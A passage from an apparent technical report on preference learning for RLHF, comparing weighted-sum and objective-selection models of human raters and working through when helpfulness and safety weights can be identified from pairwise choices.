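# Which Objective Is the Rater Comparing? Selection Models and the Identifiability of Objective Weights in Preference Learning

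## What is being estimated: objectives, choices and weights

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of chatbot answers, ask which is better, train a reward model to predict the verdicts, and then train the chatbot to score well with that reward model. People can judge an answer by several criteria, such as accuracy, helpfulness or safety. Developers and their auditors often want to know how much each criterion counted, which they usually express as a set of weights. But the data don't include people's reasons for their verdicts.

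Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a private individual's email address. One answer supplies it, and the other declines and suggests writing to the person's employer. Two raters, Ana and Ben, both prefer the refusal, so their records are identical, but they chose it for different reasons. Ana thought the refusal was about 2 points less useful on some scale but 3 points safer, and she chose it because the safety gain was larger. Ben considered only which answer could do less harm.

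Now a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. One answer gives the dose, and the other only tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The evasive answer is safer by 1 point and less helpful by 4. Ana picks the answer that gives the dose, while Ben, still looking only at safety, picks the evasive one. The first pair alone gave no reason to expect them to disagree here.

Real datasets contain such pairs. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) shows one in which a request involving email gets a refusal and an informative answer. The paper's reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the refusal higher, and the one trained only on helpfulness scored the informative answer higher. The cautious answer does not always win. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a widely used public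 set of comparisons from Anthropic, in which the losing answer politely declines to give out Senator Warren's home address. For that project, a language model screened 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs and judged the losing answer safe in 87% of them, so by that measure most losing answers were not rejected for being unsafe.

Anthropic collected part of HH-RLHF by asking raters for the more helpful answer and part by asking about harm. Pooling the parts turns the objective behind each verdict into what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls "hidden context", which is anything that affects a verdict but is not given to the model that learns from it.

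### Two models of the rater

An objective is one respect in which a rater can judge two options. There are $K$ objectives, indexed by $k$. The score difference $d_k$ is the first option's score on objective $k$ minus the second option's. With the refusal as the first option, the email pair has $d_{help} = -2$ and $d_{safe} = +3$. It is a conflict pair because one objective favours the first option and another favours the second. Ana and Ben will agree on pairs without a conflict, apart from slips, so most of the argument about weights concerns conflict pairs.

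Raters do slip, and the usual way to allow for it is the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write it in the standard form. Each option has a utility $u$, and the rater chooses option A over option B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u(A) - u(B)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A utility difference of 0 gives a choice probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding a constant to every utility does not change it.

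The Bradley-Terry model leaves open where the utility comes from. In the weighted-sum model, the rater multiplies each score difference by a trade-off weight $w_k$ and adds up:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big).$$

Ana is such a rater, with both weights equal to 1. Her total on the email pair is +1, so she picks the refusal 73% of the time. On the painkiller pair her total is −3, and she picks the evasion 5% of the time.

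In the selection model, the rater first picks an objective, with selection probability $\pi_k$, and then compares the options on that objective alone:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \pi_k \, \sigma(\beta_k d_k).$$

The sensitivity $\beta_k$ determines how quickly the rater becomes more reliable at picking the better option on objective $k$ as the score difference grows. Each term is a Bradley-Terry model with a single objective, and together the terms form a mixture model, in which each answer comes from one of several hidden components.

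The two formulas differ only in where σ is placed. The weighted-sum rater combines the objectives before choosing, while the selection rater chooses on one objective each time, so the objectives are combined only in the statistics across many answers. Ben, a rater with $\pi_{safe} = 1$, is the same as a weighted-sum rater with $w_{help} = 0$, and no experiment on his choices could separate the two descriptions. The models differ for a rater who switches between objectives, such as Chloe, a third rater, who goes by safety on most pairs and by helpfulness on the rest.

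Much of the literature assumes that raters add up the objectives. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) describe earlier approaches that assume the expert combines the objectives internally, with unknown weights, before answering. They avoid this assumption by letting the expert declare two options incomparable. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe a person who must choose between sparing her mother and sparing a thousand strangers. She may hold both priorities firmly but have no rate at which to trade them, which a forced answer hides. In their framework, Bradley-Terry is the special case in which everything a person cares about is reduced to one score difference.

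### Three things that "weight" can mean

People who work with several criteria have long disagreed about what "weight" means. *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making* (1999) states in its abstract that weights have different meanings under different aggregation rules and that many researchers neglect this. For pairwise preferences, at least three meanings are in use.

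In the weighted-sum model, $w_{help}/w_{safe}$ is the number of safety points that make up for one lost point of helpfulness. This ratio depends on the units. If the analyst scores safety from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, $w_{safe}$ falls by a factor of ten even though the rater's preferences haven't changed. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, the UK Government Analysis Function (2024) warns against asking people how important a criterion is based on its name alone, because they tend to give something like safety a very high weight even when the best and worst options hardly differ on it. It recommends asking how important the swing from the worst level to the best is.

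Chloe has no constant rate of exchange. One can still ask how much extra safety would leave her choice probability unchanged after a small loss of helpfulness. Differentiating the selection formula gives, per point of helpfulness,

$$\frac{\pi_{help}\,\beta_{help}\,\sigma'(\beta_{help}\, d_{help})}{\pi_{safe}\,\beta_{safe}\,\sigma'(\beta_{safe}\, d_{safe})},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of σ. Suppose she goes by safety 80.3% of the time and both sensitivities are 2. Near a tie the rate is 0.24. On a pair where the safer answer is 1 point safer and 2 points less helpful, it is 0.04. Someone who reports "the" trade-off for Chloe has reported a property of the pairs as much as of her.

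The **share of comparisons**, $\pi_k$, is the proportion of verdicts decided by objective $k$. It can be mistaken for a normalised rate of exchange because it has no units and the shares add up to 1. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit a model whose "mixing weights" are shares of this kind, because each is the prior probability that a ranking came from a given cluster.

**Readiness to notice.** Raters notice some objectives more readily than others. In the softmax version of selection, each objective has a number called a logit, and the selection probabilities are the exponentiated logits divided by their sum. If the logits depend on what is in the pair, how readily a rater notices an objective can differ from the share of comparisons it decides. For example, suppose a rater judges by safety whenever two answers differ on it and by helpfulness otherwise. In a set of recipe questions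 where one pair in twenty has a safety difference, safety decides only 5% of the comparisons, even though the rater notices every safety difference.

Not noticing an objective also differs from noticing it and caring little about it. Economists who study choice call the former "attribute non-attendance" and have found it hard to measure. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) used a flexible model and estimated that about 23% of the sample had no sensitivity to waiting time, but found no such group for the other attributes. Some earlier studies had reported much higher rates of non-attendance, many of which turned out to be artefacts of more restrictive models. The 23% may also be an artefact, because the model ruled out positive coefficients on waiting time, and that constraint alone could produce a cluster of people at zero.

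Which meaning of "weight" matters depends on the decision. A developer who sets reward weights for training needs a rate of exchange, because the optimiser will trade one objective against the other at that rate. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which the developers chose the weights. Asked for a sexually explicit scene, a model trained with weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness refused flatly. With 0.5 on each, it refused but offered to write a romantic scene instead. Learning that safety decided 80% of their raters' verdicts would not have justified a weight of 0.8, because that share doesn't measure how much helpfulness raters would give up for harmlessness. Developers can use a good estimate of the rate as advice, but they still have to choose the weights. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Bai and colleagues,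 who built HH-RLHF, collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately and re-weighted the two objectives afterwards, so they could choose the balance themselves.

Someone who wants to describe the raters needs the shares. For example, an auditor checking whether a workforce paid any attention to safety needs $\pi_{safe}$, because a fitted $w_{safe}$ measures something else. Readiness matters to people who write the instructions or design the rating screen, and to anyone who wants to apply an estimate to a dataset with a different mix of pairs.

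### Identifiability, and why more data may not help

In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) asks whether we would know a parameter if we knew everything that unlimited data of the given kind could reveal. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if both are compatible with the same such knowledge. A parameter is identifiable if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. Drago and colleagues apply this definition to preferences by treating two accounts of an expert as observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of comparisons.

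A mild case of non-identifiability occurs in almost every fit. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025), the choice formula multiplies a vector of weights by a positive scale η, and the two affect choices only through their product. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 with a scale of 4 therefore give the same choice probabilities as weights of 1 and 3 with a scale of 1. Analysts resolve this by convention, for instance by making the weights sum to 1, which doesn't change the ratio between them.

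In other cases, no convention resolves the ambiguity. Suppose every pair in a dataset compares an answer that is 1 point safer with one that is 1 point more helpful, and raters choose the safer answer 73.1% of the time. Under the weighted-sum model, this rate determines only that $w_{safe} - w_{help} = 1$. Weights of 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety fit perfectly, and so do 3 and 4, although the first pair makes safety twice as valuable as helpfulness and the second makes it only a third more valuable. The data are also perfectly consistent with a rater like Chloe, who never adds scores together.

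The standard error on the 73.1% is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.44 with 10,000. More answers reduce this sampling error, but they don't help us choose among the three descriptions, because all three predict the same percentage. A different kind of pair would help. The table gives the probability, under each description, that the rater chooses the safer answer.

| Description of the rater | 1 safer, 1 less helpful | 1 safer, 2 less helpful | 2 safer, 1 less helpful |
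|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, helpfulness 1, safety 2 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| Weighted sum, helpfulness 3, safety 4 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.993 |
| Selection (Chloe), safety 80.3%, sensitivities 2 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.812 |

A modest number of answers to the second kind of pair would distinguish these three. Those answers would not identify the selection model in general, because there are three unknowns here (one selection probability and two sensitivities) and only two observed frequencies.

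Suppose an analyst assumes the weighted-sum model and fits it to Chloe's answers in the table. The first two kinds of pair give two equations in two unknowns, with the solution $w_{help} = 0.10$ and $w_{safe} = 1.10$, so safety seems to count eleven times as much as helpfulness. The first and third kinds give $w_{help} = -0.53$ and $w_{safe} = 0.47$, so Chloe seems to dislike helpfulness. Both fits are perfect, and the weights are identifiable within the weighted-sum model because each dataset fixes them uniquely. But Chloe is the same in both cases, and neither set of weights describes her.

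Data containing all three kinds of pair would reveal the misfit, but a standard fit still produces estimates. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the fit returns the model in the fitted family whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, on average over the pairs in the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Changing the mix of pairs can therefore change the estimates, even with infinite data.

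### Are the scores known, and who does the switching?

The difficulty of the estimation depends partly on whether the analyst knows the scores on each objective. If so, the $d_k$ are given and only a few numbers remain to be estimated, although whether the data determine them still depends on which pairs the raters saw. If not, the analyst has to infer the objectives along with their weights, and Li and colleagues show that two quite different mixtures can then produce identical rankings.

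Scores can come from people, as in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. The drop could occur because raters combine the objectives differently or because the overall question is harder to answer.

Scores can also come from single-objective reward models like those of Tanwar and Atanasova, but these scores should be treated as known only with care. Their harmlessness models preferred the right answer in 99% of test pairs about refusing offensive requests, but in only about 6% of pairs from a test where responding was correct. Such a score seems to measure refusal at least as much as safety. An analyst who uses it as $d_{safe}$ will estimate the weight of the wrong objective, even though the estimate may be very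 precise.

The other fact is whether selection varies within one rater or between raters. If 70% of verdicts on some kind of conflict pair favour the safer answer, every rater might be like Chloe and go by safety 70% of the time, or 70% of the raters might always go by safety and the other 30% never. Both cases give the same pooled data and the same formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues average over a hidden variable that can stand for either the objective behind a comparison or the person who made it, and the clusters of Li and colleagues can likewise be criteria or groups of annotators.

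The analyst can detect the difference only by knowing which rater gave each answer. If each rater judges two pairs of this kind without slips, all of them will favour the same side both times if they are fixed types, but only 58% will (0.7² + 0.3²) if they switch independently from pair to pair.

The right remedy for a developer depends on whether raters have fixed types or each rater switches between objectives. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) warns that treating all disagreement as noise encourages averaging. With fixed types, the average may describe nobody, and hiring different people would change the share of each type. If each rater switches, new hires from the same pool would switch too, so the developer would do better to change the question.

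## Choosing a model: the rater picks an objective at random or by softmax

A rater who switches between objectives, as Chloe does, has to settle on one of them for each pair, and a model of her needs a rule for that step. The rules considered here all fit one formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k s_k \, \sigma(\beta_k d_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the chance that objective $k$ decides this particular pair. They disagree about what $s_k$ depends on. Under fixed selection it is a constant. Under pair-dependent selection it rises with the size of the score difference, so a glaring gap in safety draws attention to safety. Under the joint softmax it rises with how high the two options score on the objective between them, even if they hardly differ on it.

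Suppose a user asks how to replace a wall socket. Answer A gives full instructions but never mentions switching off the power. Answer B is vaguer, but it starts by telling the user to switch off the power at the fuse box. A is 2 points more helpful and 4 points less safe, so $d = (2, -4)$ with helpfulness first. Both sensitivities are 1. By default, a fourth rater, Dan, compares answers on helpfulness for 70% of pairs and on safety for the other 30%.

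### Fixed selection

When Dan goes by helpfulness he picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and when he goes by safety he picks it with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. Fixed selection averages the two:

$$0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.62.$$

A weighted-sum rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has a total of 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 and picks A with probability 0.55. We could not tell the two raters apart from a few dozen answers to this pair. But if A were 14 points less safe instead of 4, the weighted-sum rater's probability would drop to 0.06, while Dan's would stay at 0.62, because he ignores safety on seven pairs in ten however dangerous A is. Fixed selection is therefore a doubtful description of anyone who overlooks small hazards but notices large ones.

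The formula comes from the theory of discrete choice, which economists and psychologists developed to explain choices among things like buses and brands. It starts from a rule Duncan Luce proposed in 1959: each option has a positive value, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the options' total value. With two options and values of the form $e^{u}$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues call it "Bradley-Terry-Luce". Economists call it the binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

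*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) introduces an "attribute rule" that applies Luce's rule twice. Each attribute has a value, and each option has an intensity on each attribute. The decision maker first picks an attribute with probability proportional to its value, then picks an option with probability proportional to its intensity on that attribute. If every option has every attribute, and the intensities are $e^{\beta_k u_k}$, where $u_k$ is the option's score on objective $k$, this becomes fixed selection. This translation into scores is this report's own. The attribute rule is slightly more general because an attribute that neither option has cannot be picked, and its probability is redistributed among the others. This is one way to model the rater of recipe questions who would notice any safety difference but rarely sees one.

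A mixture model of this kind is also called a latent class model. The mixture of ranking models that Li and colleagues fit reduces to a mixture of Bradley-Terry models when each ranking has two items. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe the choices of language models with the same two steps, drawing component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then applying Bradley-Terry with that component's scores. They also let each component's choice be a fair coin flip some of the time, because language models asked to settle a hard dilemma sometimes state that they are picking at random.

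In both papers the components' scores are free and must be estimated from the data, whereas in Dan's model the scores on helpfulness and safety are given. Free scores make a good fit less informative. Gul and colleagues prove that mixtures of Luce rules can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, where a random utility model is one in which the decision maker draws a utility function at random and then maximises it. A mixture with enough free components can therefore fit raters who never select an objective. Known scores restrict the model much more, so if it is wrong, it is more likely to fit badly.

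Under fixed selection, the overall preference probability must be a linear combination of the probabilities on each criterion, with the same coefficients for every pair. According to *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), the combination is non-linear in most problems. Suppose raters choose helpfulness 70% of the time and safety 30% of the time. If raters asked only about helpfulness prefer A 88% of the time, and raters asked only about safety prefer it 2% of the time, the overall figure must be 62.2%, and the same 70/30 weighting must hold for every other pair.

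This formula also appears in work where $\pi_k$ represents a system's uncertainty about the user's objective, rather than how a rater selects one. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system that helps a user find a suitable language model by showing responses in pairs. The system assigns a probability to each hidden objective the user might have, computes the chance of each verdict under each objective, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Averaging the verdict chances, weighted by these probabilities, gives a fixed-selection formula with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

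Suppose such a system already had the scores and asked Dan about 20 pairs in which one answer is 2 points more helpful and 2 points less safe. He would pick the more helpful answer about 65% of the time. The system would multiply the odds in favour of helpfulness by $e^2$, or about 7.4, each time he did so, and divide them by the same factor each time he picked the safer answer. After 20 answers, the probability it assigns to helpfulness being his only objective would typically exceed 99.9%, although he goes by helpfulness on only 70% of pairs.

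### Selection that depends on the pair

Pair-dependent selection lets the differences compete for the rater's attention:

$$s_k = \frac{\exp(a_k + \lambda |d_k|)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j + \lambda |d_j|)}.$$

The number $a_k$ sets how often the rater picks objective $k$ when all the differences are the same size, and λ sets how strongly the rater favors objectives with large differences. With λ = 0, the model reduces to fixed selection. As λ grows, the rater comes closer to always picking the objective with the largest difference.

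Take Dan's base shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and set λ = 0.5. The 2-point difference in helpfulness multiplies its base share by $e^{1}$, which gives 1.90. The 4-point difference in safety multiplies its base share by $e^{2}$, which gives 2.22. Helpfulness now decides 46% of his comparisons of these two answers and safety 54%, so the probability of choosing A is

$$0.46 \times 0.881 + 0.54 \times 0.018 = 0.42.$$

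Dan now usually rejects A, where before he usually chose it, although his base shares haven't changed. If A is 14 points less safe, he almost always looks at safety, and the probability that he chooses A falls to 0.005. The weighted-sum rater's probability is 0.06, so a rater who never trades off objectives can still avoid dangerous answers more reliably than one who does.

The softmax model depends on the units in which each objective is scored. Under fixed selection, $\beta_{safe}$ absorbs any rescaling of safety, just as $w_{safe}$ does in the weighted sum. Under softmax selection, a safety scale with ten times as many points would also make the model treat every safety difference as ten times as noticeable to the rater. The analyst needs either scales on which a point means about the same for each objective, or a separate λ for each objective.

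*Attention-Entropy Random Utility* (Ghaderi, 2026) derives this exponential form of attention for a closely related model. The decision maker dislikes departing from habitual rates of attention, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and also dislikes being left undecided. Minimising the sum of the two penalties gives attention probabilities equal to the habitual rates multiplied by $e^{-\alpha H}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. Here $H$ is the entropy of the resulting choice, which measures how close it is to a coin toss, and $\alpha$ is the weight on indecision. Replacing the penalty $\alpha H$ with a reward $\lambda|d_k|$ in the same minimisation gives the formula above. The substitution is this report's own, but it keeps the main idea, because a large difference on an objective makes the choice on that objective less of a coin toss.

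The two versions differ when differences are large. With two options, $H$ lies between 0 and log 2, so entropy can never shift the odds between two objectives by more than a factor of $2^{\alpha}$. With α = 2 the limit is a factor of 4, and Dan would choose A with probability 0.51 if he attended to one objective at a time. A rater who selects objectives by entropy can therefore keep overlooking a danger that he would attend to under the λ version once the difference was large enough.

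Ghaderi's decision maker can also attend to several attributes at once and add up their utilities, so the model covers raters who sometimes select and sometimes combine. At α = 0, attention is uniform and the formula averages logit probabilities over subsets of attributes. Ghaderi describes uniform attention as a case in which the model reduces to ordinary logit, but this average can differ from a logit on the summed utilities. For utility differences of 2 and −4, the three logit probabilities (first attribute alone, second alone, both together) average 0.34, while a logit on the sum gives 0.12. So α does not measure how much a rater combines attributes rather than selecting one, and testing whether α = 0 does not test the weighted-sum model.

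*MiCRo* (2025) falls between fixed and pair-dependent selection. Its mixture weights depend on the prompt but not on the two answers, so a medical question could make the rater more likely to compare the answers on safety, but the size of the safety gap between them would not affect that probability. Dan would have one set of shares for questions about wiring and another for questions about recipes.

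### A joint softmax over options and objectives

Luce's rule can also apply to features. For the socket question the list has four entries: A's helpfulness, A's safety, B's helpfulness and B's safety. Give each a score $u_k$, with any sensitivity already multiplied in. The rater picks one entry by softmax and chooses the answer it belongs to:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\sum_k e^{u_k(A)}}{\sum_k \left[e^{u_k(A)} + e^{u_k(B)}\right]}.$$

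This model describes a rater who forms a noisy impression of every feature of both answers and chooses the answer that made the strongest single impression. The probabilities match exactly if the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution. Economists use the same assumption to derive the logit from random utilities. Someone may well have proposed the formula for preference learning before, since it is Luce's rule applied to a longer list, but the derivations that follow are worked out here.

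Call $T_k = e^{u_k(A)} + e^{u_k(B)}$ the total attractiveness of objective $k$ across the two options. Multiplying and dividing each term of the numerator by $T_k$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \underbrace{\frac{T_k}{\sum_j T_j}}_{s_k} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{e^{u_k(A)}}{T_k}}_{\sigma(u_k(A) - u_k(B))}.$$

So the rater in effect chooses an objective by its total attractiveness and then applies Bradley-Terry on that objective alone. This is a selection model in good standing. Now leave the objectives aside and collect the terms by option. With

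$$V(A) = \log \sum_k e^{u_k(A)},$$

the same probability is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{V(A)}}{e^{V(A)} + e^{V(B)}} = \sigma\big(V(A) - V(B)\big).$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model with a single utility $V$ for each answer. Here, a rater who selects an objective and a rater who gives each answer one overall score have the same choice probabilities. The overall score $V$ is a log-sum-exp of the $u_k$, not a weighted sum. It is at least the highest $u_k$ and at most $\log K$ above it.

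The joint softmax therefore describes a rater who judges each answer mainly by its best feature. An answer that scores 5 on helpfulness and 0 on safety has $V = 5.007$. If its safety score falls to −10, $V$ only falls to 5.000. A restaurant reviewer might work like this, but it is an odd assumption about someone checking for harm, since a terrible safety score barely counts against the answer.

The closest model in discrete choice theory is the cross-nested logit. In a nested logit, a person picks a group of alternatives and then one alternative within it, and the cross-nested version allows the groups to overlap. Here the groups are the objectives, and they overlap because both options belong to every group. Such models usually have a parameter τ for how similar the alternatives in a group are. The chance of picking group $k$ is proportional to $(e^{u_k(A)/\tau} + e^{u_k(B)/\tau})^{\tau}$,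 and the choice within it has probability $\sigma(d_k/\tau)$. The joint softmax is the case τ = 1. Gul and colleagues note that a cross-nested logit can look like two applications of Luce's rule on any one set of options, but that its parameters change when the options do. $s_k$ also changes with the options, so an analyst can't apply an estimate from one set of pairs to another.

### The zero point works as a weight

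Fixed and pair-dependent selection use only score differences, and so does the weighted sum. The joint softmax uses the scores themselves. Suppose A scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and B scores 0 and 4. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^2 + e^0}{e^2 + e^0 + e^0 + e^4} = \frac{8.4}{64.0} = 0.13.$$

Now add 3 to both answers' helpfulness. The scores become (5, 0) and (3, 4), the differences are still (2, −4), and

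$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^5 + e^0}{e^5 + e^0 + e^3 + e^4} = \frac{149.4}{224.1} = 0.67.$$

Adding a constant $c_k$ to every score on objective $k$ multiplies each of that objective's terms by $e^{c_k}$, so the choice of zero point acts as a weight on the objective. Adding 3 to every helpfulness score multiplies the helpfulness terms by about 20 and raises the share of this pair's comparisons decided on helpfulness from 13% to 75%.

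This matters when the scores come from single-objective reward models. If the developers trained those models on pairwise data with the Bradley-Terry formula, the training determined only the differences between scores within a prompt, and the zero point is arbitrary. If an analyst puts these scores directly into a joint softmax, the objective weights depend on those arbitrary zero points. Estimating an offset $c_k$ for every objective except one fixes this. The last offset can stay at zero because adding the same constant to all objectives changes nothing. Gul and colleagues' attribute rule doesn't have this problem, since multiplying every option's intensity on one attribute by the same constant doesn't change the choice probabilities.

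The table compares the models. The last column lowers A's safety score to 14 points below B's.

| Model | Share of comparisons decided by helpfulness when A is 4 less safe | Chance of choosing A: 2 more helpful, 4 less safe | Chance of choosing A: 2 more helpful, 14 less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed selection, shares 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Pair-dependent selection, λ = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
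| Joint softmax, A = (2, 0), B = (0, 4) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Joint softmax, 3 added to helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | none | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The joint softmax also inherits an old problem with Luce's rule, which Gul and colleagues illustrate with a slight variation on an example by the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose a traveller who doesn't care about colour chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time. If there are three buses of different colours, we would expect the traveller to still take the train 40% of the time. But Luce's rule treats each bus as a separate option, which reduces the train's share to 18%.

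In the joint softmax, duplicate objectives can have the same effect as the duplicate buses. Suppose the analyst splits safety into "safety" and "harmlessness", and each answer gets the same score on both. Safety then has twice as many terms as before, and the chance of choosing A falls from 0.13 to 0.08. Splitting an objective has no such effect under fixed selection, because the two copies can share the old $\pi_k$. To avoid the effect in a joint softmax, the analyst would have to notice that the two criteria were duplicates and subtract log 2 from each copy's offset.

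A model with several objectives can apply a softmax to the expert's verdict rather than to the choice of objective. Drago and colleagues use a softmax over four verdicts: A is better, B is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The scores for the first two are plus and minus half the sum of the utility differences. The score for incomparability grows with the spread of those differences, so the expert is more likely to call A and B incomparable when the objectives conflict.

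For the socket pair, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give utility differences of 1.4 and −1.2. With plausible settings (a score of 1 for equivalence, a conflict sensitivity of 1 and no extra leaning towards incomparability), the expert calls the answers incomparable 57% of the time. A wins 55% of the verdicts that name a winner, as in the weighted-sum model. Neither this expert nor the one in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* selects an objective. Both use the same formula to pick a winner, but the expert in that paper can't call the answers incomparable and has to choose.

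### Which models allow cycles

Under the joint softmax, the data can't contain a majority cycle, where most answers favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The objective that usually decides can change from pair to pair, but each option still has a single utility $V$, and most answers favour the option with the higher $V$. If A's is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, explains cycles by different attributes dominating different comparisons, which is right for some selection models but not for the joint softmax.

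Fixed and pair-dependent selection have no such utility behind them. Consider three answers with scores on accuracy, clarity and safety:

- A: 3, 2, 1
- B: 1, 3, 2
- C: 2, 1, 3

Suppose the three objectives have equal base shares and sensitivities of 1. A beats B by 2 points on accuracy and loses by 1 point on each of the others. Under fixed selection, the chance of choosing A is (0.881 + 0.269 + 0.269)/3 = 0.473, so the rater prefers B 52.7% of the time. By the symmetry of the scores, C beats B and A beats C by the same margin, which completes a cycle. The cycle arises because σ flattens out, so a 2-point lead counts for less than twice as much as a 1-point lead. All three answers would tie under a weighted sum with equal weights or under the joint softmax.

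Pair-dependent selection with λ = 0.5 reverses the cycle. The rater now picks the objective with the 2-point lead 45% of the time instead of a third, so A beats B 54.5% of the time, B beats C, and C beats A. The direction changes at λ of about 0.19, where the two effects cancel and the three answers tie. The absence of a cycle in a few triples therefore doesn't show that the raters have a single utility.

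Under fixed selection, a rater's preferences can form a cycle with only two objectives. Suppose Dan compares three answers with helpfulness and safety scores of (0, 4), (0.5, 2) and (1, 0). He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third 53% of the time, because the preferred answer is 2 points safer in each case. Yet he prefers the third to the first 52% of the time. This happens because a 4-point lead in safety counts for little more than a 2-point lead, while a 1-point lead in helpfulness counts for nearly twice as much as a half-point lead.

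Gul and colleagues use the attribute rule to construct a stronger cycle, in which each option beats the next 60% of the time. There are three equally valuable attributes, and each option lacks a different one. Options r and s share one attribute, on which r has four times the intensity of s, so r wins there 80% of the time. Option r always wins on the attribute that s lacks and always loses on the one that r lacks. The average of 0.8, 1 and 0 is 0.6, and the other two match-ups work the same way.

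The joint softmax avoids cycles only because its similarity parameter τ is exactly 1. If τ is 0.5 in the nested version and A, B and C keep the same scores, the result is a cycle with majorities of 52.8%. An analyst who adopts the joint softmax for its convenient single utility should treat transitivity as an assumption about the raters, one that a slightly more flexible model would not need.

Chawla and colleagues looked for cycles and near-cycles in the choices of seven open-weight language models on four tasks. They tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. Every choice model with one utility per option and independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition, including the weighted sum and the joint softmax. The language models violated it by more than sampling error allows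 in nearly all cases, and still did so with the prompt wording and option order held fixed.

In one case, gpt-oss-20b had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. The test counts against a single utility for these models. It doesn't favour fixed over pair-dependent selection, since both can violate the condition. Chawla and colleagues also list comparison on several dimensions and correlated noise as possible causes.

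The size of a cycle is more informative than its existence. Fixed selection amounts to drawing a ranking of the options at random, and any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two thirds. Pair-dependent selection doesn't have this limit, because the rater's probability of choosing each objective can vary with the pair. If the scores of A, B and C are three times as large and λ is still 0.5, each majority in the cycle is 70% under pair-dependent selection and 64% under fixed selection.

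The ceiling applies to all random utility models in Gul and colleagues' sense. Chawla and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for models with independent, identically distributed noise around one score per option, which can't produce cycles. In the broader sense, fixed selection is a random utility model that can produce cycles, and pair-dependent selection need not be a random utility model. Ghaderi's model also falls outside the broader class, because adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which is impossible in a random utility model. In an example with two equally popular options, A and B, adding a near-copy of A raises B's share from 50% to 59%.

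## Choosing a model: the rater picks by size of difference or by order

If λ and both sensitivities are very large, Dan's choices are no longer random. He always compares two answers on the objective that separates them most and picks the one that does better on it. Psychologists and economists have proposed several rules in which the scores determine the choice. A rater may go by the largest difference, work through the objectives in a fixed order, eliminate answers that lack some feature, or add up only the few features that stand out. The rule matters to an analyst because the same choices can reveal a ratio of weights under one rule and only an order of priority under another.

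### The largest weighted difference

Under this rule the rater multiplies the size of each score difference by a positive weight, finds the largest result, and ignores everything else:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \, w_k |d_k|, \qquad \text{choose A if } d_{k^*} > 0.$$

In the wall-socket pair, A is 2 points more helpful and 4 points less safe than B. With equal weights, the safety gap is larger, so the rater picks B. If helpfulness has three times the weight of safety, the weighted gaps are 6 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, so the rater picks A. Adding the weighted differences leads to the same choices, since the totals for A relative to B are −2 and +2.

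With two objectives this always happens. If neither objective opposes the other, both rules choose the answer that is better. If they conflict, suppose objective 1 favours A and objective 2 favours B. Then

$$w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 = w_1|d_1| - w_2|d_2|.$$

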